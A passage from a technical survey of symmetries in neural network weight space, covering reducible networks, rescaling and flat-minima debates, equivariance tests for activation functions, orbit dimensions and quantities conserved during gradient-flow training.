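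Fukumizu and Amari tested this on the architecture of the shared example, with two logistic units and no biases. The target was 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus slight noise, at 100 random inputs. The best single-unit network had incoming weight 0.475 and outgoing weight 0.984. They split this unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, and computed the error at a million random settings nearby. The error was higher at all of them. Training can therefore get stuck at the even split, although two units could fit the target almost perfectly. Outgoing weights of 1.984 and −1 give the same function, but that setting is a saddle point.

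*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends the construction to deep networks. For ReLU networks, Fukumizu and colleagues showed that adding inactive units at a minimum always gives another minimum, while splitting a unit gives only saddle points under mild conditions. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a case in which every way of splitting a unit at a local minimum gives another local minimum. This case requires that small changes to the unit's incoming weights do not affect its activity on the training inputs, as with a ReLU unit that is off for all of them.

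### The Fisher information matrix loses rank

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution of the data depends on each parameter. For a network whose output has Gaussian noise of variance 1, the entry for two weights is the average over the inputs of the product of f's derivatives with respect to those weights. If some combination of the derivatives is zero for every input, the matrix has less than full rank and no inverse.

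For two logistic units, the derivatives with respect to u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ are σ(v₁x), σ(v₂x), u₁xσ′(v₁x) and u₂xσ′(v₂x). In the shared example these four functions are linearly independent, so the rank is 4. If V is (ln 9, ln 9), the first two functions are equal and the last two are proportional, so the rank is 2. If V is (ln 3, ln 9) and U is (1, 0), the last derivative is zero and the rank is 3. Fukumizu proved in 1996 that, for tanh networks, the matrix is singular exactly where the network is reducible.

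This undermines standard statistical methods that rely on the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2001) note in *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons* that the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an estimate, fails at these points. In a 2006 overview, they add that the maximum likelihood estimate does not become Gaussian even with unlimited data, and that common criteria for choosing the size of a model, such as AIC and BIC, fail. Sumio Watanabe developed a statistical theory for such models. He calls a model singular if its parameters are not identifiable or its Fisher matrix is not always invertible.

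Reducible settings have zero volume, but their neighbourhoods can be large. When a single tanh unit with small weights u and v is fitted to the zero function, its error is roughly proportional to (uv)². If both weights range from −1 to 1, (uv)² is below 0.0001 on 5.6% of the square. For comparison, u² + v², which is zero at a single point, is below 0.0001 on only 0.008% of the square.

### Counting the pieces

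Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted the flat pieces that make up these sets. They considered networks without biases and excluded ReLU and linear activations. They assumed that the smallest network that fits the target perfectly has r hidden units, and that its weights are unique up to relabelling those units.

A network with m > r units then has a connected set of perfect settings made of T(r, m) flat pieces. For r = 2 and m = 3 there are 12 pieces. One unit has zero outgoing weight in six of them, and two units are duplicates in the other six. For r = 3 and m = 4 there are 60 pieces. One extra unit is always enough to connect all r! relabelled copies, using moves like those in the table above.

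Proving that no other setting fits perfectly requires stronger assumptions. The inputs must cover the whole input space, and the activation must be smooth, non-zero at zero, and have infinitely many non-zero derivatives of both even and odd order there. The sum of softplus and a logistic function meets these conditions, but neither function does on its own. In the shared example with the logistic function, the setting with V = (ln 3, −ln 9, 0) and U = (1, −1, 2) computes the right function but lies on none of the 12 pieces. This setting is also isolated, so without an output bias the full fibre is not connected.

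Şimşek and colleagues also counted the critical pieces that arise from splitting the units of networks too small to fit the target. Critical pieces outnumber perfect pieces in networks slightly larger than the target needs. If the target needs 30 units and the network has 31, their formulas give about 6.6 critical pieces per perfect piece for every distinct critical point of the 29-unit network. If the network has 300 units, the perfect pieces outnumber all the critical ones by more than 25,000 to 1, provided that the smaller networks don't have too many distinct critical points. These counts don't determine how often training ends on each kind of piece, but in experiments with a target that needed four units, networks with five units found a perfect fit from only some of 50 random starts, whereas networks with 45 units found one consistently.

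### The complete fibre of a reducible tanh network

In 2023, Farrugia-Roberts described the complete fibre of every reducible setting of a tanh network with an output bias. The description comes from an algorithm that reduces any setting to a standard form. The algorithm first uses the four reducibility conditions to remove redundant units one at a time, merging them with other units or moving them into the output bias where necessary. It then flips and sorts the remaining units, as for an irreducible network. Two settings compute the same function exactly when they have the same standard form.

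Running the algorithm backwards gives the fibre. A history lists which units the algorithm merged, moved into the bias, flipped or reordered. Each possible history corresponds to a set of weights defined by simple equations. For example, the outgoing weights of a merged group must have a fixed sum, after sign changes for flipped units. The fibre is the union of these sets.

Farrugia-Roberts also proved that this fibre is connected by paths made of straight segments. Sign flips don't disconnect it, because a spare unit can take on the opposite incoming weights of another unit and then gradually replace it. If at least half the units are spare, seven segments are enough to connect any two settings in the fibre, however wide the network, because the spare units then provide enough temporary storage to move all the others at once.

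### Recovering weights from outputs

This geometry has a practical use in recovering the weights of a network, the teacher, that someone can query but not inspect. They can train a second network, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs. If the student has the same width as an irreducible tanh teacher and matches it on every input, its weights are the teacher's up to relabelling and sign flips. Training seldom produces an exact match. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 students with four hidden units on a teacher of the same size, and none reached zero error.

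Wider students do much better, but they contain redundant units. Expand-and-Cluster, which appeared at a conference in 2024, removes them in four steps:

1. Find a width at which the training error comes close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starts.
3. Pool the students' incoming weight vectors and group similar ones. Copies of a teacher unit recur across students, whereas spare units differ from one student to the next. Keep the large, well-aligned groups and replace each with a single unit.
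4. Fine-tune the resulting network on the teacher's outputs.

The researchers built 150 small teacher networks designed to be hard to imitate. With students four times as wide, the method recovered 118 of them to within numerical precision. It found the right number of units in 111 of these cases and up to four extra units in the other seven.

They also recovered teachers trained to classify images. The next table gives some results for one hidden layer. Cosine distance is 0 for weight vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones.

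| Images | Activation | Teacher's units | Recovered units ÷ teacher's units | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | logistic | 256 | 1.08 | 0.00038 |
| MNIST (digits) | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.00013 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | logistic | 64 | 1.06 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0024 |

The directions are accurate in every row, but the method returned nearly twice as many units as the ReLU teacher for CIFAR10 had. It also needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just the most likely class. Standard pruning methods, which delete weights or units from a trained network, did worse in a comparison on MNIST, and none reached both a low error and the right size.

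Recovery also depends on the choice of queries. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues applied Expand-and-Cluster to a teacher with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 parameters. When they queried it with the 60,000 MNIST training images, the students' training error fell to about 0.0001, but the recovered weights had a mean cosine distance of 0.715 from the teacher's. The students' error on images of clothing was about 5, so they had matched the teacher on the queries without learning its function.

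To fix this, Beiser and colleagues added copies of the images with noise that made all pixels brighter or all pixels darker. This varies the input to each hidden unit far more than noise with an average of zero, which largely cancels out over 784 pixels. With 180,000 queries, the mean cosine distance fell to 0.000000025. By also assembling new images from patches of old ones, they recovered a 512-unit teacher from only 5,000 original images.

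Other methods choose their queries one by one and come with proofs, but only for special networks. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives such a method for multi-layer networks with polynomial activations whose output is a convex function of the input. For each layer, the method first uses slopes calculated from the outputs to estimate the space that the incoming weight vectors span. Many sets of vectors span the same space, so a second stage finds the individual vectors.

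### Exactly or only nearly redundant?

Exact duplicates should not arise in ordinary training. Şimşek and colleagues show that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, units that start out different cannot become identical in finite time, though they may converge towards each other. Two units that already have identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical, because their gradients are identical too.

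In small, noise-free problems, the remaining differences can be negligible. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students with ten hidden units on a teacher with four, and all 50 reached an error below 10⁻¹⁶. They classified all 500 hidden units as either copies of teacher units or units with no net effect. The units with no net effect included 34 with vanishing outgoing weight and 54 that cancelled in pairs. In larger problems, Martinelli and colleagues found only approximate duplicates, along with other redundant units that pointed in arbitrary directions, so their method compares several students.

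By design, these students had more units than their task required, but networks trained on real data may have no spare units. The image classifiers that served as teachers show little sign of exact redundancy. Expand-and-Cluster would have merged duplicate units and removed units that had no effect, yet it never returned fewer units than the teacher had. However, the surplus units it returned could hide a few such mergers or removals.

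Training can also produce duplicates in a network that needs all its units. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, analysed two-unit ReLU students of two-unit teachers whose outgoing weights had opposite signs. In the local minima they found, both student units align with the same teacher unit, so the student is reducible but does not compute the teacher's function.

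Farrugia-Roberts called for measuring how common near-reducibility is among networks that arise in training. Similar incoming weights are not enough to show that a network is near-reducible. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes regions in which two units' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. For example, logistic units with incoming weights 1.01 and 1 and outgoing weights 100 and −100 look like a cancelling pair, but at x = 1 they contribute 0.196 to the output, close to the logistic function's slope at that point. In the limit the pair computes xσ′(x), which no single logistic unit can compute, so merging the two units would change the function.

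## 2015 to 2023: continuous exact symmetries and the test that finds them

Spare units are not the only source of continuous freedom. In a ReLU network, even a unit that the network needs has a scale that the function does not determine. For any c > 0, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c therefore multiplies its activity by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c restores its contribution to the output:

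(u/c)·max(0, c v·x) = u·max(0, v·x)

With ReLU in place of the logistic function, the shared example gives f(1) = ln 3 + ln 9 ≈ 3.30. Doubling the first incoming weight and halving the first outgoing weight now gives 0.5 ln 9 + ln 9, again 3.30. Each unit can have its own factor c, and the factors can vary continuously, so the weights of a ReLU network with h working units lie on an h-dimensional surface of equivalent weights.

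Two equivalent networks on this sheet usually compute different functions after one step of gradient descent, because multiplying an incoming weight by c divides the derivative of the loss with respect to it by c. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) designed an optimiser that avoids this problem. Two networks that differ by a rescaling still differ by the same rescaling after each of its updates.

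### Rescaling and the argument about flat minima

Many researchers have suspected that trained networks do well on new data because training tends to reach flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to show that the usual measures of flatness cannot support this explanation as they stand.

A single ReLU unit shows why. Let f(x) = u·max(0, vx), with one training input x = 1, target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function, max(0, x). The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue at each of these minima is u² + v².

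| v | u | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |

Rescaling the weights can increase both measures of sharpness without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues proved this for any ReLU network with one hidden layer at a minimum with a non-zero Hessian. Multiplying all incoming weights by α and dividing all outgoing weights by α divides the incoming block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the outgoing block by α², so a suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. To raise the highest loss nearby, they shrink the incoming weights until the ball around the minimum contains a point where those weights are all zero. The network's output is constant at that point, so the loss there is at least that of the best constant prediction.

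An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low. This volume is infinite at every minimum, so it cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. In the example, the region where uv is within 0.1 of 1 is a strip whose height at each v is 0.2/v. The strip has area 0.2 between v = 1 and v = e, and gains another 0.2 each time v grows by a factor of e, so its total area is infinite.

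In deeper ReLU networks, rescaling can make all the non-zero eigenvalues large at once, except for a number equal to the size of the smallest weight matrix. This answers the objection that a few sharp directions do not matter if most are flat. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for one measure, which looks for the highest loss only within a random subspace. They questioned what one can conclude from a measure that can change while the function stays the same, but they did not dispute the observation that networks which generalise well tend to sit in flatter minima than other networks found by training.

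One way to repair such a measure is to take its lowest value on the orbit. In the example, u² + v² is at least 2uv, with equality when u = v, and 2uv depends only on the function. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) applies this idea to another symmetry, in the softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Another repair is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight, as *ASAM* (2021) does. Changing u and v by up to 10% each multiplies uv by between 0.81 and 1.21 from any starting point on the curve.

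Even invariant measures of sharpness do not reliably explain generalisation, though. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions of the relative measure on image classifiers and language models, both trained from scratch and fine-tuned. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models made fewer errors on data unlike their training data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the relationship in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the setting. Flatness provably implies generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flatness may find networks that generalise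 badly too, or may still find ones that generalise well.

In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) rebuilt the theory on the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. For a network that fits its training data exactly, with squared error, flatness on this space is measured by the average squared size of the output's gradient at the training inputs. If small deviations from such a solution do not grow on average under stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η, this measure is at most 2B/η. Miyagawa tested 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate on a ReLU network with ten hidden units, and all eleven stable combinations satisfied the bound. Under further assumptions about the network and the data, a low value of the measure also implies that the output changes slowly with the input and that the network generalises.

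This removes the ambiguity from rescaling, but the trace of the Hessian still depends on how one measures distance in the quotient space. In the one-unit example, the quotient has a single coordinate, p = uv, and the loss ½(p − 1)² has second derivative 1. In the coordinate q = 10p, the same loss has second derivative 0.01. Dinh and colleagues had also objected that any change of coordinates can alter flatness, whether or not the network has symmetries.

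### The equivariance test

Rescaling works because ReLU lets a positive factor pass through it. Zhao, Ganev and colleagues generalised this into a test for many kinds of activation, in the paper that introduced the "hidden symmetry group", which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. Suppose a group G of invertible h × h matrices acts on the weights by

g·(U, V) = (Uπ(g)⁻¹, gV)

where π assigns an invertible matrix to each g and respects composition, so that π(gg′) = π(g)π(g′). This is the earlier action of GLₕ, except that the matrix that acts on U may differ from the one that acts on V. Zhao and colleagues require that

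σ(gz) = π(g)σ(z) for every g in G and every vector z

This property is called equivariance. If it holds, the new output is Uπ(g)⁻¹σ(gVx) = Uπ(g)⁻¹π(g)σ(Vx) = Uσ(Vx), so the action is an exact symmetry. Conversely, if the output stays the same for all weights and inputs, then π(g)⁻¹σ(gz) must equal σ(z) for every z, because a suitable V and x produce any z, and a suitable U isolates any entry of the result.

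Four cases follow almost at once:

- **Linear networks.** If σ(z) = z, every invertible matrix passes with π(g) = g, so the group is all of GLₕ.
- **Homogeneous activations.** These satisfy σ(cz) = c^α σ(z) for c > 0. Any diagonal matrix with positive entries passes, and π raises its entries to the power α. For ReLU, α is 1. For squared ReLU, max(0, z)², α is 2, so doubling a unit's incoming weights requires dividing its outgoing weights by four.
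- **Radial activations.** These multiply the whole vector z by a number that depends only on its length. Rotations and reflections don't change the length, so they pass with π(g) = g.
- **Relabelling.** If σ acts on each entry separately and in the same way, every permutation matrix passes with π(g) = g.

With biases, g also multiplies the hidden biases and leaves the output bias unchanged. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Attention layers in a transformer multiply two vectors, called queries and keys, with no non-linear function in between. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the output unchanged if the key weights undergo the matching inverse change, as in a linear network.

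Radial activations are less familiar than the others. Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters (2021) studied them in general in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks*. One example, the squashing function, keeps a vector's direction and changes its length from r to r²/(r² + 1), so it commutes with rotations. It takes (3, 4), which has length 5, to about (0.58, 0.77). A quarter turn then gives (−0.77, 0.58), and turning (3, 4) to (−4, 3) before squashing gives the same result. ReLU does not commute with the turn, because it leaves (3, 4) unchanged but takes (−4, 3) to (0, 3).

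Ganev and colleagues used rotations to shrink networks without changing their functions. In the shared example with the squashing function, V = (ln 3, ln 9) has length 2.46. A rotation turns V into (2.46, 0) and U = (1, 1) into a vector whose first entry is 1.34. The second unit now receives and outputs zero for every x, so it can be deleted. The output at x = 1 stays 1.15. In general, a bias-free radial network with one hidden layer and n inputs never needs more than n hidden units.

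The test covers only changes that multiply V by a fixed matrix and U by a matching one. It cannot find the spare-unit moves described earlier, which depend on the network's particular weights. It also misses the logistic sign flip, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) contains a constant. The test does find the flip if the output bias counts as the outgoing weight of an extra unit that always outputs 1, since 1 − σ(z) is then a linear combination of the two units' activities.

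### The logistic function passes only for relabelling

Earlier in 2022, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues had worked out a version of the same test in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For a given activation σ, they looked for every invertible matrix A for which there is a matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. They call the group of such matrices A the intertwiner group.

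Their argument first shows that A can't mix units. Differentiating entry i of the equation with respect to zⱼ gives

σ′((Az)ᵢ)·aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ·σ′(zⱼ)

Suppose row i of A has two non-zero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. Hold zⱼ fixed and vary zₖ. The right side stays constant, but (Az)ᵢ takes every possible value, so the left side changes unless σ′ is constant, which would make σ a straight line. So each row of A has only one non-zero entry. Because A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, so A is a monomial matrix, meaning a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

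It remains to find the values of a and b for which a single unit satisfies σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z. For the logistic function, setting z = 0 gives ½ = b/2, so b = 1. Then σ(az) = σ(z), and since σ is strictly increasing, a = 1. The diagonal matrix is therefore the identity, and only permutations remain. In the shared example, doubling the input multiplies the logistic output by 1.2 at z = ln 3 (from 0.75 to 0.9) but by 0.4 at z = −ln 3 (from 0.25 to 0.1), so no single change to the outgoing weight can compensate for both.

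Permutations form a finite group, so one permutation cannot be changed gradually into another. The logistic function does not pass the test for any continuous group. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that for the usual sigmoid the equation holds only when g is the identity. This is correct for continuous groups, but it overlooks permutations, which the same paper gives as an example of the test.

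The single-unit question settles the other common activations as well:

| Activation | Matrices that pass | π(g) |
|---|---|---|
| z | All invertible matrices | g |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scaling | g |
| zᵈ, with d at least 2 | Permutations with non-zero scaling | Entries of g to the power d |
| tanh, sine | Permutations with sign flips | g |
| Gaussian curve, e^(−z²/2) | Permutations with sign flips | Absolute values of the entries of g |
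| Logistic, GELU | Permutations | g |

*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) determines the largest groups for ReLU, sine and tanh. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024) instead determines which activations each group allows. If an activation is applied to each entry separately and is not a straight line, only monomial matrices can pass the test. Permutations are the only matrices that pass for every continuous activation. A continuous group of rotations can therefore be exact symmetries of this kind only if the activation acts on several units together, as a radial activation does.

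Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative common in language models, turns the exact rescaling symmetry into an approximate one. GELU resembles ReLU for large inputs, but Godfrey and colleagues proved that only permutations pass the test for GELU. They also measured the error from scaling the input instead of the output. For normally distributed inputs and a large factor λ, the typical error is about 0.127λ, or about a fifth of the typical output, so rescaling a GELU unit by a large factor changes the function noticeably.

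The researchers compared matrices from the ReLU group with rotations on an image classifier with ReLU activations. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix of one kind or the other, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers. The later layers can in principle undo a matrix from the ReLU group exactly, but no change to the next layer's weights undoes a random rotation on every input. The classifier lost much less accuracy with the ReLU group matrix than with the rotation.

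### How large the orbits are

For continuous groups, the orbit-stabiliser rule uses dimensions instead of sizes, so an orbit's dimension is the group's dimension minus the stabiliser's. If the weights are at a minimum of the loss, so is every point on their orbit, and the Hessian has at least as many independent flat directions as the orbit has dimensions.

Start with a linear network that has more hidden units than inputs or outputs, and suppose U and V have full rank, as almost all matrices do. A matrix g leaves the weights unchanged if gV = V and Ug⁻¹ = U. Writing g = I + N, the conditions become NV = 0 and UN = 0. The first means that N sends the n-dimensional space spanned by the columns of V to zero, so only h − n independent directions are left on which N can do anything. The second means that every output of N lies in the space that U sends to zero, which has dimension h − m. N therefore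 has (h − n)(h − m) free entries, and the orbit has dimension

h² − (h − n)(h − m) = h(n + m) − nm

This is the number of weights minus the number of entries in the product UV, as expected if the function determines only UV. In the shared example, h = 2 and n = m = 1, which gives the three-dimensional surface found earlier. If h is no larger than n or no larger than m, then N = 0 and the orbit has the full dimension h².

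The stabiliser for rescaling is trivial if every unit has at least one non-zero incoming weight, because only a factor of 1 leaves that weight unchanged. The orbit therefore has dimension h at any network width.

A rotation or reflection g leaves the weights unchanged if it fixes every column of V and every row of U. For almost all weights, these n + m vectors are as linearly independent as h dimensions allow. If h is at most n + m, at most the identity and a reflection fix them all, and the orbit has the dimension of the whole group, C(h, 2) = h(h − 1)/2. If h is larger, g can rotate the h − n − m directions perpendicular to all these vectors, so the orbit has dimension C(h, 2) − C(h − n − m, 2).

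Zhao and colleagues published a table of these dimensions. Their entry for linear networks agrees with this calculation, but the other two do not for wide layers. They give max(n, m) for rescaling and C(h, 2) − C(h − max(n, m), 2) for rotations. For a network with 3 inputs, 10 hidden units and 2 outputs, the results are:

| Group | Dimension from the stabiliser | Dimension in the published table |
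|---|---|---|
| GLₕ (linear) | 44 | 44 |
| Positive rescaling | 10 | 3 |
| Rotations | 35 | 24 |
| Relabelling | 0 | – |

The cause is that the proof computes all the stabilisers at one special pair of matrices, U₀ and V₀, that contain an identity block and are otherwise zero. There, every unit after the first max(n, m) has only zero weights, so rescaling it has no effect. The columns of V₀ and the rows of U₀ also point along the same axes, so they span only max(n, m) dimensions instead of n + m. Typical weights have neither property. Using this special pair is harmless for linear networks, because (h − n)(h − m) depends only on the ranks of U and V.

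The smallest network that shows the error for rotations has one input, three hidden units and one output, so V and U are three-dimensional vectors. If they are not parallel, every small rotation moves at least one of them, and the orbit has dimension 3. If they are parallel, as in the special pair, a rotation about their common axis moves neither, and the dimension drops to 2, which is the published value.

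### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists encountered the linear version of this problem in factor analysis, long before neural networks were common. Factor analysis explains the correlations between many observed variables, such as test scores, by a few unobserved factors. Each variable is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, and the weights are called loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the correlations unchanged.

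Suppose an arithmetic test has loadings (0.8, 0) on two factors and a vocabulary test has loadings (0, 0.8). These loadings suggest two separate abilities, one for each test. Rotating by 45 degrees changes them to (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, 0.57), which suggests one general ability that raises both scores and another factor that raises arithmetic scores but lowers vocabulary scores. Both accounts fit the data equally well. Louis Thurstone devoted much of a 1935 book to this problem and proposed choosing the rotation with the simplest pattern of loadings. Later methods such as varimax automate the choice by looking for a rotation in which loadings are either large or close to zero. Such a rule makes the answer unique by applying the analyst's preference for simplicity, which doesn't come from the data.

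In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi warned about interpreting single units because he assumed that neural networks have something like this rotation problem. The equivariance test shows that linear and radial networks do have it, but rules out exact mixing of this kind for ReLU, tanh and logistic networks. Shalizi also guessed that equivalent weights form many copies of one continuous set. This fits the ReLU symmetries described so far, because rescaling produces an h-dimensional sheet and the h! ways to relabel h distinct units give h! separate copies of it.

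## 2018 to 2026: which of the equivalent weight settings training reaches

In ReLU and linear networks, the starting weights largely determine which of the equivalent weight settings training reaches, because an idealised form of training keeps certain combinations of the weights constant. Logistic networks have no combination that stays constant whatever the training data.

### Combinations of weights that stay constant

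Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights θ move with velocity θ̇ = −∇L(θ), where L is the loss. A continuous symmetry leaves the output unchanged, so L is constant along each orbit. The gradient therefore has no component along the orbit, so the weights always move at right angles to it.

Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor slightly above 1 moves vⱼ in the direction vⱼ and uⱼ in the direction −uⱼ. The right angle then means

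vⱼ·v̇ⱼ − uⱼ·u̇ⱼ = 0

The left side is half the rate of change of |vⱼ|² − |uⱼ|². This difference, called the unit's imbalance, therefore keeps its initial value for any data and loss. The units' imbalances are the diagonal entries of VVᵀ − UᵀU. A hidden bias counts as one more incoming weight. For squared ReLU, the quantity that stays constant is |vⱼ|² − 2|uⱼ|².

Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, trace this law to work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee proved in 2018 that it also holds for ReLU networks of any depth, even where the loss has no derivative. Kunin and colleagues extended the method to other one-parameter symmetries in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to larger groups in the paper that introduced the equivariance test.

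In the ReLU version of the shared example, the imbalances are (ln 3)² − 1 ≈ 0.21 and (ln 9)² − 1 ≈ 3.83. Doubling the first incoming weight and halving the first outgoing weight raises the first imbalance to 4.58. As the factor c grows from 0 to infinity, the imbalance c²|v|² − |u|²/c² rises steadily from −∞ to ∞, so each value occurs exactly once. If gradient flow ends on a given sheet of rescaled networks, the initial imbalances determine where on that sheet it ends. The initial imbalances can also affect which function training finds, since equivalent networks usually stop being equivalent after one gradient step.

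In a linear network, any h × h matrix M gives a direction (−UM, MV) along the orbit. The right-angle condition holds for all of these directions, so every entry of VVᵀ − UᵀU stays constant. In the linear version of the shared example, this matrix has three independent entries and the network has four weights, so gradient flow can only move along a curve. If training starts at V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 1), this curve meets the three-dimensional surface of solutions that compute (ln 27)x at a single point, V = (1.49, 1.11) and U = (1.11, 1.49). If gradient flow reaches this function, it therefore ends at that point, whatever the data and loss.

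### Symmetries that give no constant

A small symmetry transformation moves the weights θ in the direction Mθ. Gradient flow satisfies θ̇·Mθ = 0. If M is symmetric, θ̇·Mθ is half the rate of change of θ·Mθ, so θ·Mθ stays constant during training. For a rotation, M is antisymmetric (Mᵀ = −M), so θ·Mθ is zero for every θ and gives no information about training.

Only the differential equation remains. In a radial network with one input, two hidden units and one output, V and U are arrows in a plane, with lengths r and angles φ, and the equation is

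r²_V φ̇_V + r²_U φ̇_U = 0

Zhao and colleagues compare the two terms to angular momenta that cancel. The arrows' orientation can still change. Suppose both arrows have length 1, and V turns 10° anticlockwise while U turns 10° clockwise. U then doubles in length, so r²_U becomes 4. Next, V turns 16° clockwise while U turns 4° anticlockwise, and U shrinks back to length 1. The equation holds throughout. The arrows end with their original lengths and the same angle between them, but both have turned 6° clockwise. A falling cat turns over in a similar way, with zero total angular momentum.

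Linear networks also have rotations among their symmetries. With two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the orbit has four dimensions but VVᵀ − UᵀU gives only three constants, so the constants no longer determine a single point on it.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar found another symmetry without a constant in ReLU networks with two hidden layers. For some weights, we can add t to the bias of a first-layer unit and subtract twᵢ from the bias of each second-layer unit i without changing the output, where wᵢ is the weight connecting the two units. A matching constant C would have derivative −wᵢ with respect to the bias of unit i and 0 with respect to wᵢ. Differentiating the first by wᵢ gives −1 and the second by the bias gives 0, but these mixed derivatives must be equal, so no such C exists.

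A different symmetry in the same networks does give quantities that stay constant during training, but only in part of weight space. ReLU units whose inputs to the activation are never negative act linearly, so linear transformations can mix them without changing the output. While these units stay linear, their part of VVᵀ − UᵀU, with biases included, stays constant.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, asked whether linear and ReLU networks have any further constants. The question makes sense only for constants that hold for every dataset, because each loss also has constants of its own. For example, gradient flow on the loss w₁² + aw₂² keeps w₁²ᵃ/w₂² constant, which depends on a. A function of the weights is constant for every dataset if its gradient is at right angles to every direction in which some data could push the weights. The gradient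 must also be at right angles to the directions made possible by alternating between datasets, much as a car can shift sideways by alternating between forward and reverse while steering. The number of independent constants is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions of both kinds. For two-layer linear networks and several ReLU architectures, this number equalled the number of independent constants already known, so there are no others.

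### Sharpness depends on the starting weights

The one-unit example from the discussion of flat minima shows what the constants determine. Its loss is ½(1 − uv)², and gradient flow keeps Q = u² − v² constant, which is the imbalance with the opposite sign. Since (u² + v²)² = Q² + 4(uv)², and uv = 1 at a minimum, the non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian there is

u² + v² = √(Q² + 4)

Zhao and colleagues report twice this value, but the eigenvalues of their Hessian must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is √(Q² + 4).

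| Start (u, v) | Q | End (u, v) | Non-zero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| (10, 0) | 100 | (10.00, 0.10) | 100.02 |

All three runs learn the same function. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but in this example gradient flow reaches a very sharp minimum only from very unbalanced starting weights.

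Q also affects the speed of training. The product p = uv changes at the rate (1 − p)√(Q² + 4p²), so p approaches 1 faster when the imbalance is larger. The effect depends on the activation. In an example with activation 1/z, the constant is u² + v², and a larger value slows training.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predicted number of flat directions on a linear network with 5 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs. It has 750 weights, and the formula for the orbit's dimension gives 750 − 50 = 700. After training, 700 eigenvalues of the Hessian were at most 0.001 in magnitude. This agrees with the theory but can also be explained without symmetry, since fitting the data fixes only the 50 entries of UV and leaves 700 directions free. The other eigenvalues tended to be larger when Q was larger. In networks with non-linear activations, Q still had some, more complicated relation to the eigenvalues.

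Common ways of choosing the initial weights give only a narrow range of imbalances. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for each of several network sizes by Xavier initialisation, which in their version gives each layer's weights a variance of 1 divided by the layer's number of inputs. They measured Q, which is half the difference between the sums of squares of U and V. Its average is (m − h)/2, although the paper omits the factor of ½. With 100 inputs, hidden units and outputs, half of each sum is about 50, but Q has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of only 1. Gradient flow from such weights can reach only a small part of the set of minima.

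### Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps. In the one-unit example, let e = 1 − uv be the error and η the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes u to u + ηev and v to v + ηeu. The terms proportional to η cancel in the new value of Q, which is

(1 − η²e²)Q

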